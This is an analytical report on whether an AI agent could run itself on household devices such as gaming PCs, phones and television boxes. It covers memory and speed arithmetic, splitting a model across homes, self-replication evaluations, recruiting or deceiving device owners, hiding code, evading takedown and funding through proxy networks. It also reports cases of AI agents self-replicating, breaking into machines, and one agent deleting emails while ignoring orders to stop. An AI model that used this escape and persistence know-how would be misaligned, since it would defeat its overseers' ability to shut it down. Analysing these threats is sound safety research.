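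An agent's state includes all the text the model has read and written during the task, plus any files it is working on. At about four characters per token, 150,000 tokens of text take up less than a megabyte, so even a cheap television box could store them. As it works, the model also builds an attention cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. The cache can take up several gigabytes. A computer that loses the cache can rebuild it from the text, but if the only copy of the text is lost, the agent loses its record of the task.

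### The loop at home and the model elsewhere

In the least demanding arrangement, the model runs in a data centre, and the household device only runs the loop program and stores the state. This takes more computing power than relaying, which only copies data, but a phone or television box could do it if the tools were simple. Compiling a large program or running several browser windows would need a laptop or a gaming PC.

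The household device adds very little computing power. An operator could also run the loop in a data centre and rent household addresses through an ordinary proxy network. Moving the loop into a home would protect it if the operator lost the data-centre server, but not if the model's provider closed the operator's account, because every loop using that account would stop, however many homes they were in.

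### A whole model at home

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, so it doesn't depend on a provider's permission once somebody has a copy. The device does need enough memory to hold it:

weight memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often release models at 16 bits per parameter, and users compress them to fit smaller machines. A model's size is roughly its parameter count times the bits per parameter, so a model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 GB at 16 bits and 13.5 GB at 4 bits. For a model with 35 billion parameters, the formula gives 70 GB at 16 bits, 35 GB at 8 bits and 17.5 GB at 4 bits. *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B* (Vaughan, 2026) lists file sizes of 70, 35 and 18 to 20 GB for a model of that size. Compressed files often keep some parts at higher precision, so the formula gives a minimum.

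Compressing a model doesn't have to make it much worse. Kahawatungu's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* reports that this 30-billion-parameter model, built for agents, scored 51.6% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified at 16-bit precision and 52.8% at 4-bit precision.

The attention cache also needs memory. The design that Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, published for Qwen3.8-27B implies about 65 kilobytes of cache per token at 16 bits. An agent with 100,000 tokens in its context would need another 6.6 GB. With the compressed weights, that comes to about 20 GB, which fits on a 24 GB graphics card.

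Speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, because the chip has to read the weights it uses for each new token:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A "dense" model uses all its weights for each token, while a "mixture-of-experts" model uses only a small share, so it can run faster but must still keep all its weights in memory. The table compares the formula's limits with typical speeds from Intelligibberish (2026), an unsigned website. It assumes 4-bit weights and an RTX 4090 graphics card, which reads about 1,000 GB a second.

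| Model | GB read per token | Limit (tokens per second) | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B, dense | 13.5 | 74 | 30–40 |
| Gemma 4 31B, dense | 15.5 | 65 | About 30 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, mixture of experts | 1.5 | 667 | 100–120 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, mixture of experts | 1.9 | 526 | 40–50 |

The dense models reach about half their limit. The mixture-of-experts models fall much further short, because reading the cache and other overheads take up a larger share of the time when there are fewer weights to read. Some programs predict several tokens ahead and check them in one pass, which can exceed the limit.

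Software can matter as much as hardware. Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) collects speeds that home users reported for Inkling 2 Mini, a 26-billion-parameter model. On two RTX 3090 cards, the model produced 50 tokens a second with one program and 183 to 328 with a modified version of another.

The next table applies the memory formula to four household devices. The free memory is an assumption, and many gaming PCs have less.

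| Device | Free memory | Largest model at 4 bits | What it could host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television box | 1 GB | 2 billion parameters | The loop, and at best a tiny model |
| Phone | 4 GB | 8 billion | The loop and a small model, while the phone lets it run |
| Laptop | 8 GB | 16 billion | The loop and a small model, if the owner doesn't need the memory |
| Gaming PC with a 24 GB card | 20 GB | 40 billion | The loop and any model in the table above |

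These sizes leave no room for the cache, so the practical limits are lower. A phone that reads 50 GB a second could produce at most 25 tokens a second with a 4-billion-parameter model, and would soon get hot and drain its battery.

The largest illicit proxy networks are poorly suited to running models. XCPE and BADBOX 2.0 together had millions of devices, but these were mainly television boxes and similar hardware. Salad's pool of about 16,000 daily GPUs is much smaller, but many of them could run a useful model.

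### What small models can do as agents

In late 2026, models such as Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling 2 Mini fit on one gaming graphics card and can complete some real agent tasks, though not reliably.

Qwen's own results put Qwen3.8-27B close to Claude Opus 4.6, which was among the best models when Anthropic released it in February 2026. Qwen3.8-27B scored 84.3% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of using a desktop computer, compared with 72.7% for Opus. On command-line tasks, it scored 73.0% and Opus scored 78.2%. Qwen also claims a lead on SWE-bench Pro, a coding test, but that comparison isn't fair because Qwen corrected faulty tasks and tested its other models on the new version, but used an already published score for Opus.

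On Agents' Last Exam, a collection of difficult agent tasks, Qwen3.8-27B passed 20.4% of tasks on the first attempt. Qwen3.6-27B, an earlier model of the same size, passed 10.6%, so small models are improving quickly without needing more memory.

Independent results are less favourable. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) gives both small models 20 on its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which runs only in data centres, scored 28 and cost $0.15 per task. Botmonster Tech reports that in the first independent test of Inkling 2 Mini on real coding work, the model read the code but didn't edit any files. That would be a serious flaw in an agent working without supervision, and it wasn't evident from the benchmark scores its maker published.

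Laptops can run still smaller models. In *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* (Lasn, 2026), a developer tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on his MacBook. The smallest, E4B, called tools correctly in all 14 checks. It passed three of the six checks that required a full agent loop, or five when he let it write private notes before answering. Six checks are too few for a precise score, but they suggest that calling a tool is easier for a small model than completing a series of actions.

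Lasn couldn't run the two larger models on the agent checks because other programs had left his 36 GB laptop with only 6 to 11 GB free. An attempt to load a 10 GB model caused the compilers he was using to shut down. An owner who hadn't agreed to host a model would probably notice programs shutting down much sooner than relayed web traffic.

In August 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best models that could run on a single top gaming graphics card matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Qwen's results against Opus 4.6 fit that estimate. But Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so they may be further behind in everyday use.

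In *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, Ellis also doubts that home models are only slightly behind the leading ones, even though Qwen 3.6 27B scores 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 88.6%. He cites estimates that the leading models have between 500 billion and 2 trillion parameters, which gives them far more capacity for knowledge and reasoning.

Even larger open models can have big gaps in their abilities. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that Inkling 2 Small, which scored 31 on the index, got 25% on one coding test, compared with 11% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, it got 13% and Sonnet 5.5 got 30%. Thinking Machines has promised to release the model's weights but hadn't done so at launch.

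Speed is a smaller obstacle for models that fit on one graphics card. Qwen3.8-27B averages about 110,000 tokens per task on the Intelligence Index. A gaming PC generating 35 tokens a second would take about 52 minutes per task and use about five cents of electricity, at the Salad example's rate of six cents an hour. GPT-6 Luna costs more, at 15 cents per task, but performs better. An operator using somebody else's PC wouldn't pay for the electricity.

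### A large model split across 27 homes

The best open-weight models do much better, but they are far too large for one home. According to Epoch AI, they have trailed the best closed models by an average of only four months since January 2026. One of them, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. Qwen's open flagship has 2.4 trillion. To run such a model on household machines, an operator would have to split it across several.

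A smaller, hypothetical model shows what that would involve. With 1.05 trillion parameters at 4 bits, its weights would take up

1,050 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 525 billion bytes, or 525 GB.

If each gaming PC had 20 GB free, the model would need 27 of them to hold its 525 GB (525 ÷ 20 = 26.25, rounded up). It would need 66 of the laptops in the table above, 132 phones or 525 television boxes.

A model processes each token through a series of layers, so each machine could hold a few consecutive layers and pass its results to the next machine. The last machine would send its results back to the start to produce the token, and only then could the model begin the next one. If each transfer took 40 milliseconds, the 27 transfers per token would take 1.08 seconds, even if the machines did their calculations instantly.

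The model can't produce anything if one part is missing. If each machine is online with probability *a*, independently of the others, and the operator keeps *k* copies of each of *n* parts, then the chance that every part is available is:

(1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*)^*n*

With one copy and machines that are online 90% of the time, this is 0.9^27, or about 6%. The table also includes results for 62%, the average availability researchers measured among volunteers' computers.

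| Copies of each part | Machines | Complete, if each is online 90% of the time | Complete, if each is online 62% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 6% | 0.0002% |
| 2 | 54 | 76% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 81 | 97% | 22% |
| 7 | 189 | Over 99.99% | 97% |

Copies are therefore very effective, and even 189 machines would be a small fraction of Salad's daily supply. A single copy of Kimi K3 at 4 bits would need 70 machines, and the network hops between them would take 2.8 seconds per token.

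Volunteers' computers were free for an average of 20 hours at a stretch, so a chain of 27 such machines would lose one about every 44 minutes. A replacement would need about 27 minutes to download its 20 GB share of the model at 100 megabits a second, so the spare copies have to be in place beforehand.

### When machines fail together

The table assumes that machines become unavailable independently of one another. This is unrealistic for households, because people in the same region tend to use their computers at the same time.

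Suppose the machines are available 96% of the time for 20 hours a day, but only 60% of the time for four hours in the evening, when their owners play games. The average is still 90%. With three copies of each part, the model is complete only 17% of the time in the evening and 99.8% of the time during the rest of the day. It is therefore complete 86% of the time overall, compared with 97% if availability were a constant 90%.

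Spreading the copies across time zones would reduce this problem, but it wouldn't help against a takedown. If all 81 machines find one another through the same control server, losing that server can disconnect every copy at once. A security update that removes the program from every machine has the same effect, regardless of the chance of failure given in the table. Extra copies therefore protect much less against a deliberate shutdown than against owners switching off their PCs.

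### What Petals and its successors achieved

Petals is a system that splits a model among willing participants' computers over the internet. Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (*Petals*, 2022) used it to run BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, BLOOM would have needed 44 graphics cards with 8 GB each. Storing it at 8 bits reduced that to 22 and halved the number of hops between computers.

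The user's computer, called the client, finds a chain of machines that together hold the whole model. Each machine keeps the attention cache for its own layers, and the client keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each machine. If a machine disconnects, the client finds another with the same layers and resends that data, which the replacement uses to rebuild the lost cache. A task can therefore survive the loss of any machine except the client.

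*Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) measured how fast Petals ran under different conditions. The first four rows of the table come from simulated networks.

| Model and machines | Round-trip delay | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters), 3 servers | Under 5 ms | 2.29 |
| Llama 2, 3 servers | 100 ms | 1.57 |
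| BLOOM, 12 virtual servers | Under 5 ms | 1.24 |
| BLOOM, 12 virtual servers | 100 ms | 0.57 |
| BLOOM, 14 real servers in Europe and North America | Varied | 0.83 |

These results support the hop calculation. The longer delay added about 0.2 seconds per token with three servers and 0.95 seconds with 12, or 70 to 80 milliseconds per server in both cases. Bandwidth made little difference because the machines send each other only a few kilobytes per token. A home's slow upload speed would therefore matter less than its distance from the next home.

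The 14 real servers took about 1.2 seconds per token for a model one-sixth the size of the hypothetical one. One graphics card that keeps fetching BLOOM's weights from the computer's main memory could manage at most 0.18 tokens a second, or about one every 5.6 seconds. The servers belonged to individuals and university labs and had connections of 100 to 1,000 megabits a second, so they were probably better than a random set of household PCs. The result is still good evidence that people can run a large model this way.

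Borzunov and colleagues also tested recovery, using a smaller model on four graphics cards in a single computer. They made each transfer between cards fail with a set probability while the model generated 1,024 tokens. With no failures, Petals produced 10.7 tokens a second. When 1% of transfers failed, it produced 2.17 tokens a second, while a method that restarted after every failure didn't finish within an hour. In a real network, the machine replacing a failed one would be further away and might already be busy.

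Later researchers have tried to reduce the delays. *Parallax* (2025) argues that Petals makes poor use of mixed hardware, because a slow GPU makes the faster ones in the chain wait. It proposes a scheduler that plans how to divide the model among the machines and what route to take through them. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) introduces BloomBee, which tries to reduce both the number of hops and the amount of data sent in each, using compression that doesn't change the model's answers.

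Even with better scheduling, data takes time to travel between homes. *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (2025) puts the time to send one token's data for BLOOM between two groups of machines at about 0.12 seconds. If all 27 hops took that long, each token would need more than three seconds. An operator could avoid this by keeping most hops within one region, but more of the owners would then want their PCs back at the same time.

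Some of the newer tests also differ greatly from running an agent on household devices. *Serving Chain-structured Jobs with Large Memory Footprints* (2026) tested a modified version of Petals with real European network delays, but it simulated nine machines on one server and used a 7-billion-parameter model. The average output was only 28 tokens per request.

An agent produces thousands of times as much. Inkling 2 Mini averages about 152,000 tokens per task on the Intelligence Index. At 1.08 seconds per token, such a task would take nearly two days on the 27 homes, and the chain would lose a machine about 60 times in that time. Even a model that needed only 31,000 tokens, the figure Artificial Analysis gives for Claude Sonnet 5.5, would take more than nine hours.

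The chain could produce more tokens in total than this suggests, because one machine can work on a second agent's token while a later machine works on the first agent's. That might suit an operator with many separate tasks and no deadline. Guessing several tokens ahead would also help, since the chain could check them all in one pass. If it accepted three tokens per pass on average, the two-day task would take about 15 hours.

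Machines with more memory would make a bigger difference. CHIP.pl's *W pełni lokalne AI do firmy* (2026) tested a new laptop with 128 GB of memory shared between its processor and graphics chip. If 100 GB of that were free, six such laptops could hold the hypothetical model, and the hops would take about a quarter of a second. Every part of the model would be online 53% of the time with one copy of each part, and 99.4% of the time with three. The NVIDIA software CHIP.pl used can connect several computers, but it couldn't run a model split this way because it sends each request to one computer and doesn't combine their memory.

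## Whether an AI agent could recruit and keep household hosts

Some household computers can run a useful model, but an AI agent would also have to get its code onto them and keep it there. The case for thinking that an agent could build a lasting base this way has five premises:

1. The agent can pay or deceive enough owners.
2. Its code stays on their devices.
3. The devices do more than relay traffic.
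4. Losing one server, account or device doesn't end the agent's control.
5. The money keeps coming in.

A working network would need all five premises to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true (an invented figure) and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. They probably aren't independent, because an agent capable enough to recruit owners may also be able to handle payments and repairs, which would make the combined chance higher.

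### Renting a network or running one

An agent could use household connections as an ordinary customer of a proxy service, which requires only an account and a way to pay. Some services barely check who is buying, as Spur found with NetNut. At IPRoyal's price of $4.90 a gigabyte, an agent that fetched 60 gigabytes of web pages a month would pay $294.

That money buys the agent household IP addresses, but its program and state stay on a server elsewhere. The agent can switch to a competitor if the proxy service closes, but the service can't restore the agent if the server's owner shuts it down.

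Renting graphics cards from a company like Salad comes closer to hosting, because a customer's container could hold both a model and the loop program. But the agent would have to store its state elsewhere, and Salad could end all the agent's jobs at once.

To run its own network, an agent would need most of what IPIDEA had, including software, developers willing to distribute it, control servers and a way to pay people.

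| Arrangement | What the agent has to arrange | What runs in the home | Who could end it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer of a proxy service | An account and payment | A relay | Whoever hosts the agent elsewhere |
| Customer of a GPU-sharing service | An account, payment and outside storage | A model, and possibly the loop | The service |
| Operator of its own network | Software, distribution, control servers and payouts | Whatever the software allows | Depends on the network's design |

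The five premises apply to an agent that runs its own network. Most of them don't need to hold for an agent that only rents addresses, but renting doesn't give it household hosts.

### Tests of self-replication

Researchers haven't tested whether an agent can recruit households, but they have tested whether models can copy themselves to other machines. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this with RepliBench, a set of tasks that includes passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

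According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The top models did best at obtaining money and computing power. They had more trouble copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them, the skills an agent would most need to maintain a lasting base.

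AISI warns that these tasks are simplified versions of what an agent would face outside the test. A real agent would have to complete several steps undetected, and AISI judged that models were "unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". An agent with a 60% chance at each of four steps, and one try at each, would complete all four about 13% of the time.

Later tests combined the steps. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from Palisade Research, a model broke into a machine and copied its own weights there, and the copy then did the same to another machine. The chain continued for three hops. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the weights of an open model with 122 billion parameters, it broke in and installed them 81% of the time. At 4 bits per parameter, those weights take up 61 GB, about three times the memory that a 24 GB gaming card has available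 for them.

In October 2026, Anthropic published tests of AI models on targets designed to resemble cheap home devices. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and stronger models completed the whole self-replication process on a simplified network where the researchers had removed some of the security. Banyan Hill's *The AI That Refuses to Die*, an article in an investment newsletter, reports that the network had eight virtual Android devices that were easy to get into, and that GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of the five trials and seven in the other.

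GLM-5.2 spread well, but it was too large for the devices and installed a smaller model on each one instead of copying itself. Anthropic found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, which might fit on the devices, could do many of the individual steps but couldn't yet reliably complete the process on their own.

Anthropic projects that small models could close this gap by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. The projection is only about tests like these, so it doesn't predict how well such a model would do against devices with their security intact.

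### Recruiting enough owners

The number of owners an agent needs depends on what it runs. Running the hypothetical trillion-parameter model with three copies of each part would take 81 gaming PCs. Salad gets about 16,000 GPUs a day by paying people, so it seems plausible that an agent with money could attract 81. At Salad's starting price of 18 cents an hour for an RTX 4090, running 81 of them for 22 hours a day would cost about $9,600 a month.

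Relays would cost much less, since proxy operators have paid app developers about five cents a month per user. An agent could also recruit households by deceiving them, because few people understood the permission screens that Mi and colleagues showed them.

An agent might also do work that people find too tedious. Anthropic argues that agents may be "much more willing than human attackers to put in the effort" of taking over poorly secured devices, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV* (2026). Anthropic is describing break-ins, but the same willingness would help an agent handle thousands of small payments and support requests.

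The main difficulty for an agent recruiting household hosts is that most ways of reaching them depend on somebody who can refuse. App stores have tightened their rules on proxy code, developers want to know who is paying them, and people need a reason to install a new app. In August 2026, AISI reported a case in which a software project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept, refused an agent's code. This shows that human review can stop an agent, but not how often it does.

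In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a malicious software package from one of its models had run on 15 systems after a misconfigured security evaluation. To use those machines as a base, an agent would then have to stay on them.

Criminals already use agents to take over computers. *Russian hacker turns Gemini CLI into a hacking agent, creates small-scale botnet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a man who told Google's command-line agent that he was an authorised security tester and used it to create a small botnet. In October, *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a malicious agent that looks for exposed AI models and recruits them to mine cryptocurrency. These cases suggest that agents can do some of the technical work of building a botnet, but people set up both operations.

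Other people already choose to run agent software such as OpenClaw on their home computers, so these agents don't need to recruit a host. Their owners also have a reason to keep them running. But agreeing to run an agent that works for them doesn't mean the owners have agreed to host a stranger's.

Owners can also shut down a home agent if they notice a problem. Fortune (2026) reports that Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure AI agents behave, watched her own agent start deleting her emails in bulk. It ignored her instructions to stop, so she had to do "the digital equivalent of pulling the plug". She caught the problem because she was watching, which an owner who didn't know that an agent was on the computer would have had no reason to do.

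None of these cases shows an AI agent running its own network of household machines.

### Keeping the code in place

Turnover might be manageable for a small network. If owners stayed for an average of 213 days, as the SETI@home records suggest, a group of 81 PCs would lose one about every 2.6 days. An agent that could recruit 81 owners could probably replace the two or three it lost each week. But SETI@home's volunteers liked the project, and people hosting an unknown program for money might leave sooner.

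Hidden code can stay on a household's devices even if the owners never chose to keep it. Prosecutors said that 911 S5's malware was still on people's computers ten months after the service closed, and the backdoor on Videostrong's television boxes reinstalled itself when owners deleted it. An agent could also repair a failed installation at any hour, whereas a criminal group has to pay someone to do it.

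But an agent host is harder to hide than a relay. Owners are likely to notice if a model slows down their games, and security software may start to detect the program. An agent could keep changing the program to avoid detection, but the AISI results suggest that maintaining access was among the tasks models did worst at in 2025.

Paying people openly avoids much of this trouble, but owners who know about the program can easily uninstall it. The agent would therefore have to keep paying them and give them no reason to worry.

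### Running more than a relay

For tests in October, Anthropic bought 15 Android television boxes for about $55 each, connected them and split a 26-billion-parameter model among them. According to Banyan Hill, the model ran at 0.39 tokens per second. This is good evidence that cheap devices can share a model that none of them could hold alone.

However, it was so slow that an average Intelligence Index task for Inkling 2 Mini, a model of the same size, would take four and a half days at that speed. Anthropic similarly estimated that an AI worm on low-powered hardware could take days to complete parts of the replication process, according to The Korea Times.

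Moving the 15 boxes into 15 different homes wouldn't necessarily slow token generation much. Each token took about 2.6 seconds in Anthropic's test. If the boxes were close together in that test, and each hop between homes took 40 milliseconds, the distance would add only 0.6 seconds per token, so the boxes' own speed would still be the bigger limit.

An agent that wanted to think quickly would gain more from a small number of gaming PCs than from a huge botnet of television boxes. XCPE's 1.3 million boxes would make about 87,000 groups of 15. If all the groups were online and as fast as Anthropic's, they would produce about 34,000 tokens a second in total, which fewer than 1,000 gaming PCs could match at 35 tokens a second each. Groups that worked on several tasks at once could do better.

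### Losing one part without losing control

Anthropic says a replicator like the one in its tests is hard to shut down because it has "no centralized point to shut off". If each group of devices runs its own model, there may be no control server for the police to seize and no account for a model provider to close. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that powerful AI systems run across many computers. Companies can switch off individual servers, but researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

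*Environments for killing AIs*, a 2013 forum post, describes a scenario in which a hunted AI hides copies of itself on poorly secured computers, where they wait before reassembling. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes containment, which stops an AI system from operating freely, from "threat neutralization", which removes it. He argues that governments shouldn't lift emergency measures until they have removed the threat, because a contained system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices.

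A dormant copy of an agent is easier to keep than a working one because it needs storage but no computing power, but it does nothing until something starts it. If the model is open-weight, hidden copies add little, since anyone can download the weights again. The agent's record of its task would be harder to replace, but this record is small enough to store almost anywhere, so households offer no particular advantage.

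Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, examines what the United States could do about a catastrophic AI system that had already spread around the world. He considers three extreme measures:

- **Nuclear explosions in space.** These would send out electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics. Covering a tenth of the world's land might take about 150 explosions, and buildings would protect many of the devices inside them. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack.
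- **Shutting down the internet.** The US might be able to disable the system that translates website names into IP addresses, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters there. Most lookups would probably fail after a day, but an AI system could keep using IP addresses directly.
- **Specialised AI programs.** Some would compete with the rogue system for computing power, and others would hunt for it and delete it. Vermeer considers these more promising but highly speculative.

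He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, which supports the view that a widely distributed AI system would be hard to remove. An internet shutdown would stop a model split across several homes, because its parts couldn't exchange data. A model that fit on one gaming PC could keep running, but it couldn't communicate with anyone until the connection came back.

But Vermeer assumes from the start that the system has spread or is likely to, so his conclusion isn't evidence that it could spread. He doesn't analyse household hardware, and his one comment on it favours the defenders, who could use whole data centres while the rogue system might have to "scrounge for resources among disparate devices". Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, so the two analyses aren't entirely independent.

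Existing botnets give another reason to doubt that an agent could keep its hosts. IPIDEA, 911 S5 and XCPE looked distributed, but each depended on a few domains, servers or people. A network without a control server would avoid that weakness, but if all its devices ran the same program, one security update could still remove the program from many of them. Its operator would also find it harder to fix mistakes or change plans without a central server to send instructions from.

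### Keeping the money coming in

Household devices in a proxy network can earn more than their owners are paid. At Honeygain's payout and IPRoyal's lowest price, a thousand typical devices would bring in $105,000 a month and cost $6,000 in payments to owners. An agent could sell some of its hosts' bandwidth and spend the profit on recruiting more hosts.

The calculations hold only if the network can find customers. Proxy operators spend money on sales staff and advertising, and a new network with no reputation would probably have to charge less than they do. Selling bandwidth also attracts attention, because some customers will use it to commit crimes, as 911 S5's did.

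An agent would also need somewhere to keep the money. The RepliBench results suggest that identity checks may not stop the best models for long, and an agent could avoid some of those checks by using cryptocurrency. But authorities can freeze cryptocurrency too, as they did in the SocksEscort case. If payments stopped, owners who had joined for the money would have no reason to stay.

An agent wouldn't have to pay the owners of hacked devices, so it could run a network of them on much less money, but it would have to keep hiding from the owners, their security software and the police. Mining cryptocurrency on the devices is unlikely to fund the network, given how little ESEA's hidden miner earned.

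### METR's assessments and the dispute over AI botnets

METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI agents can do, uses "rogue replication" to mean agents acquiring and maintaining the resources they need to operate independently of people, and evading shutdown. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged this "very unlikely" for OpenAI's agents over the following six months, to about April 2026.

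METR based this partly on how long a software task the agents could complete. Its worst-case forecast was that by April 2026 they would succeed half the time at tasks that take an expert 13 hours and 25 minutes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangerous capabilities, cites METR for an estimate that autonomous replication would require completing tasks that last weeks. METR also noted that agents do worse in messy real situations than on benchmarks. Some agents that could solve hour-long coding problems made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

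That would matter for a household network, whose operator must constantly deal with owners, customers and payment companies while fraud investigators look for the network. But the six months that METR's judgment covered are over, so it can't settle what agents can do now.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives more reason for concern. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. The agents couldn't make these deployments highly robust against efforts to find and stop them, though METR expected this to change substantially within months. An agent inside an AI company starts with access to powerful computers, so the finding is weak evidence about whether an agent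 could manage with gaming PCs and television boxes.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went much further, suggesting that AI might be able to hijack "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet within a year. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reported that experts doubted this was feasible. Anthropic's tests the following month support a more modest claim. The company said, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", and compared the early spread of such systems to slime mould, which grows over days.

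Defenders might not be able to stop a worm even if it spread slowly. Anthropic points out that a worm can keep growing as long as each infected device infects enough others before somebody cleans it. If each device infected 1.2 others on average, 100 devices would lead to about 620 new infections in the tenth round, compared with about 11 if the average were 0.8. Nobody has measured this average for an AI worm on real household devices, and it would depend on how quickly owners and security companies reacted.
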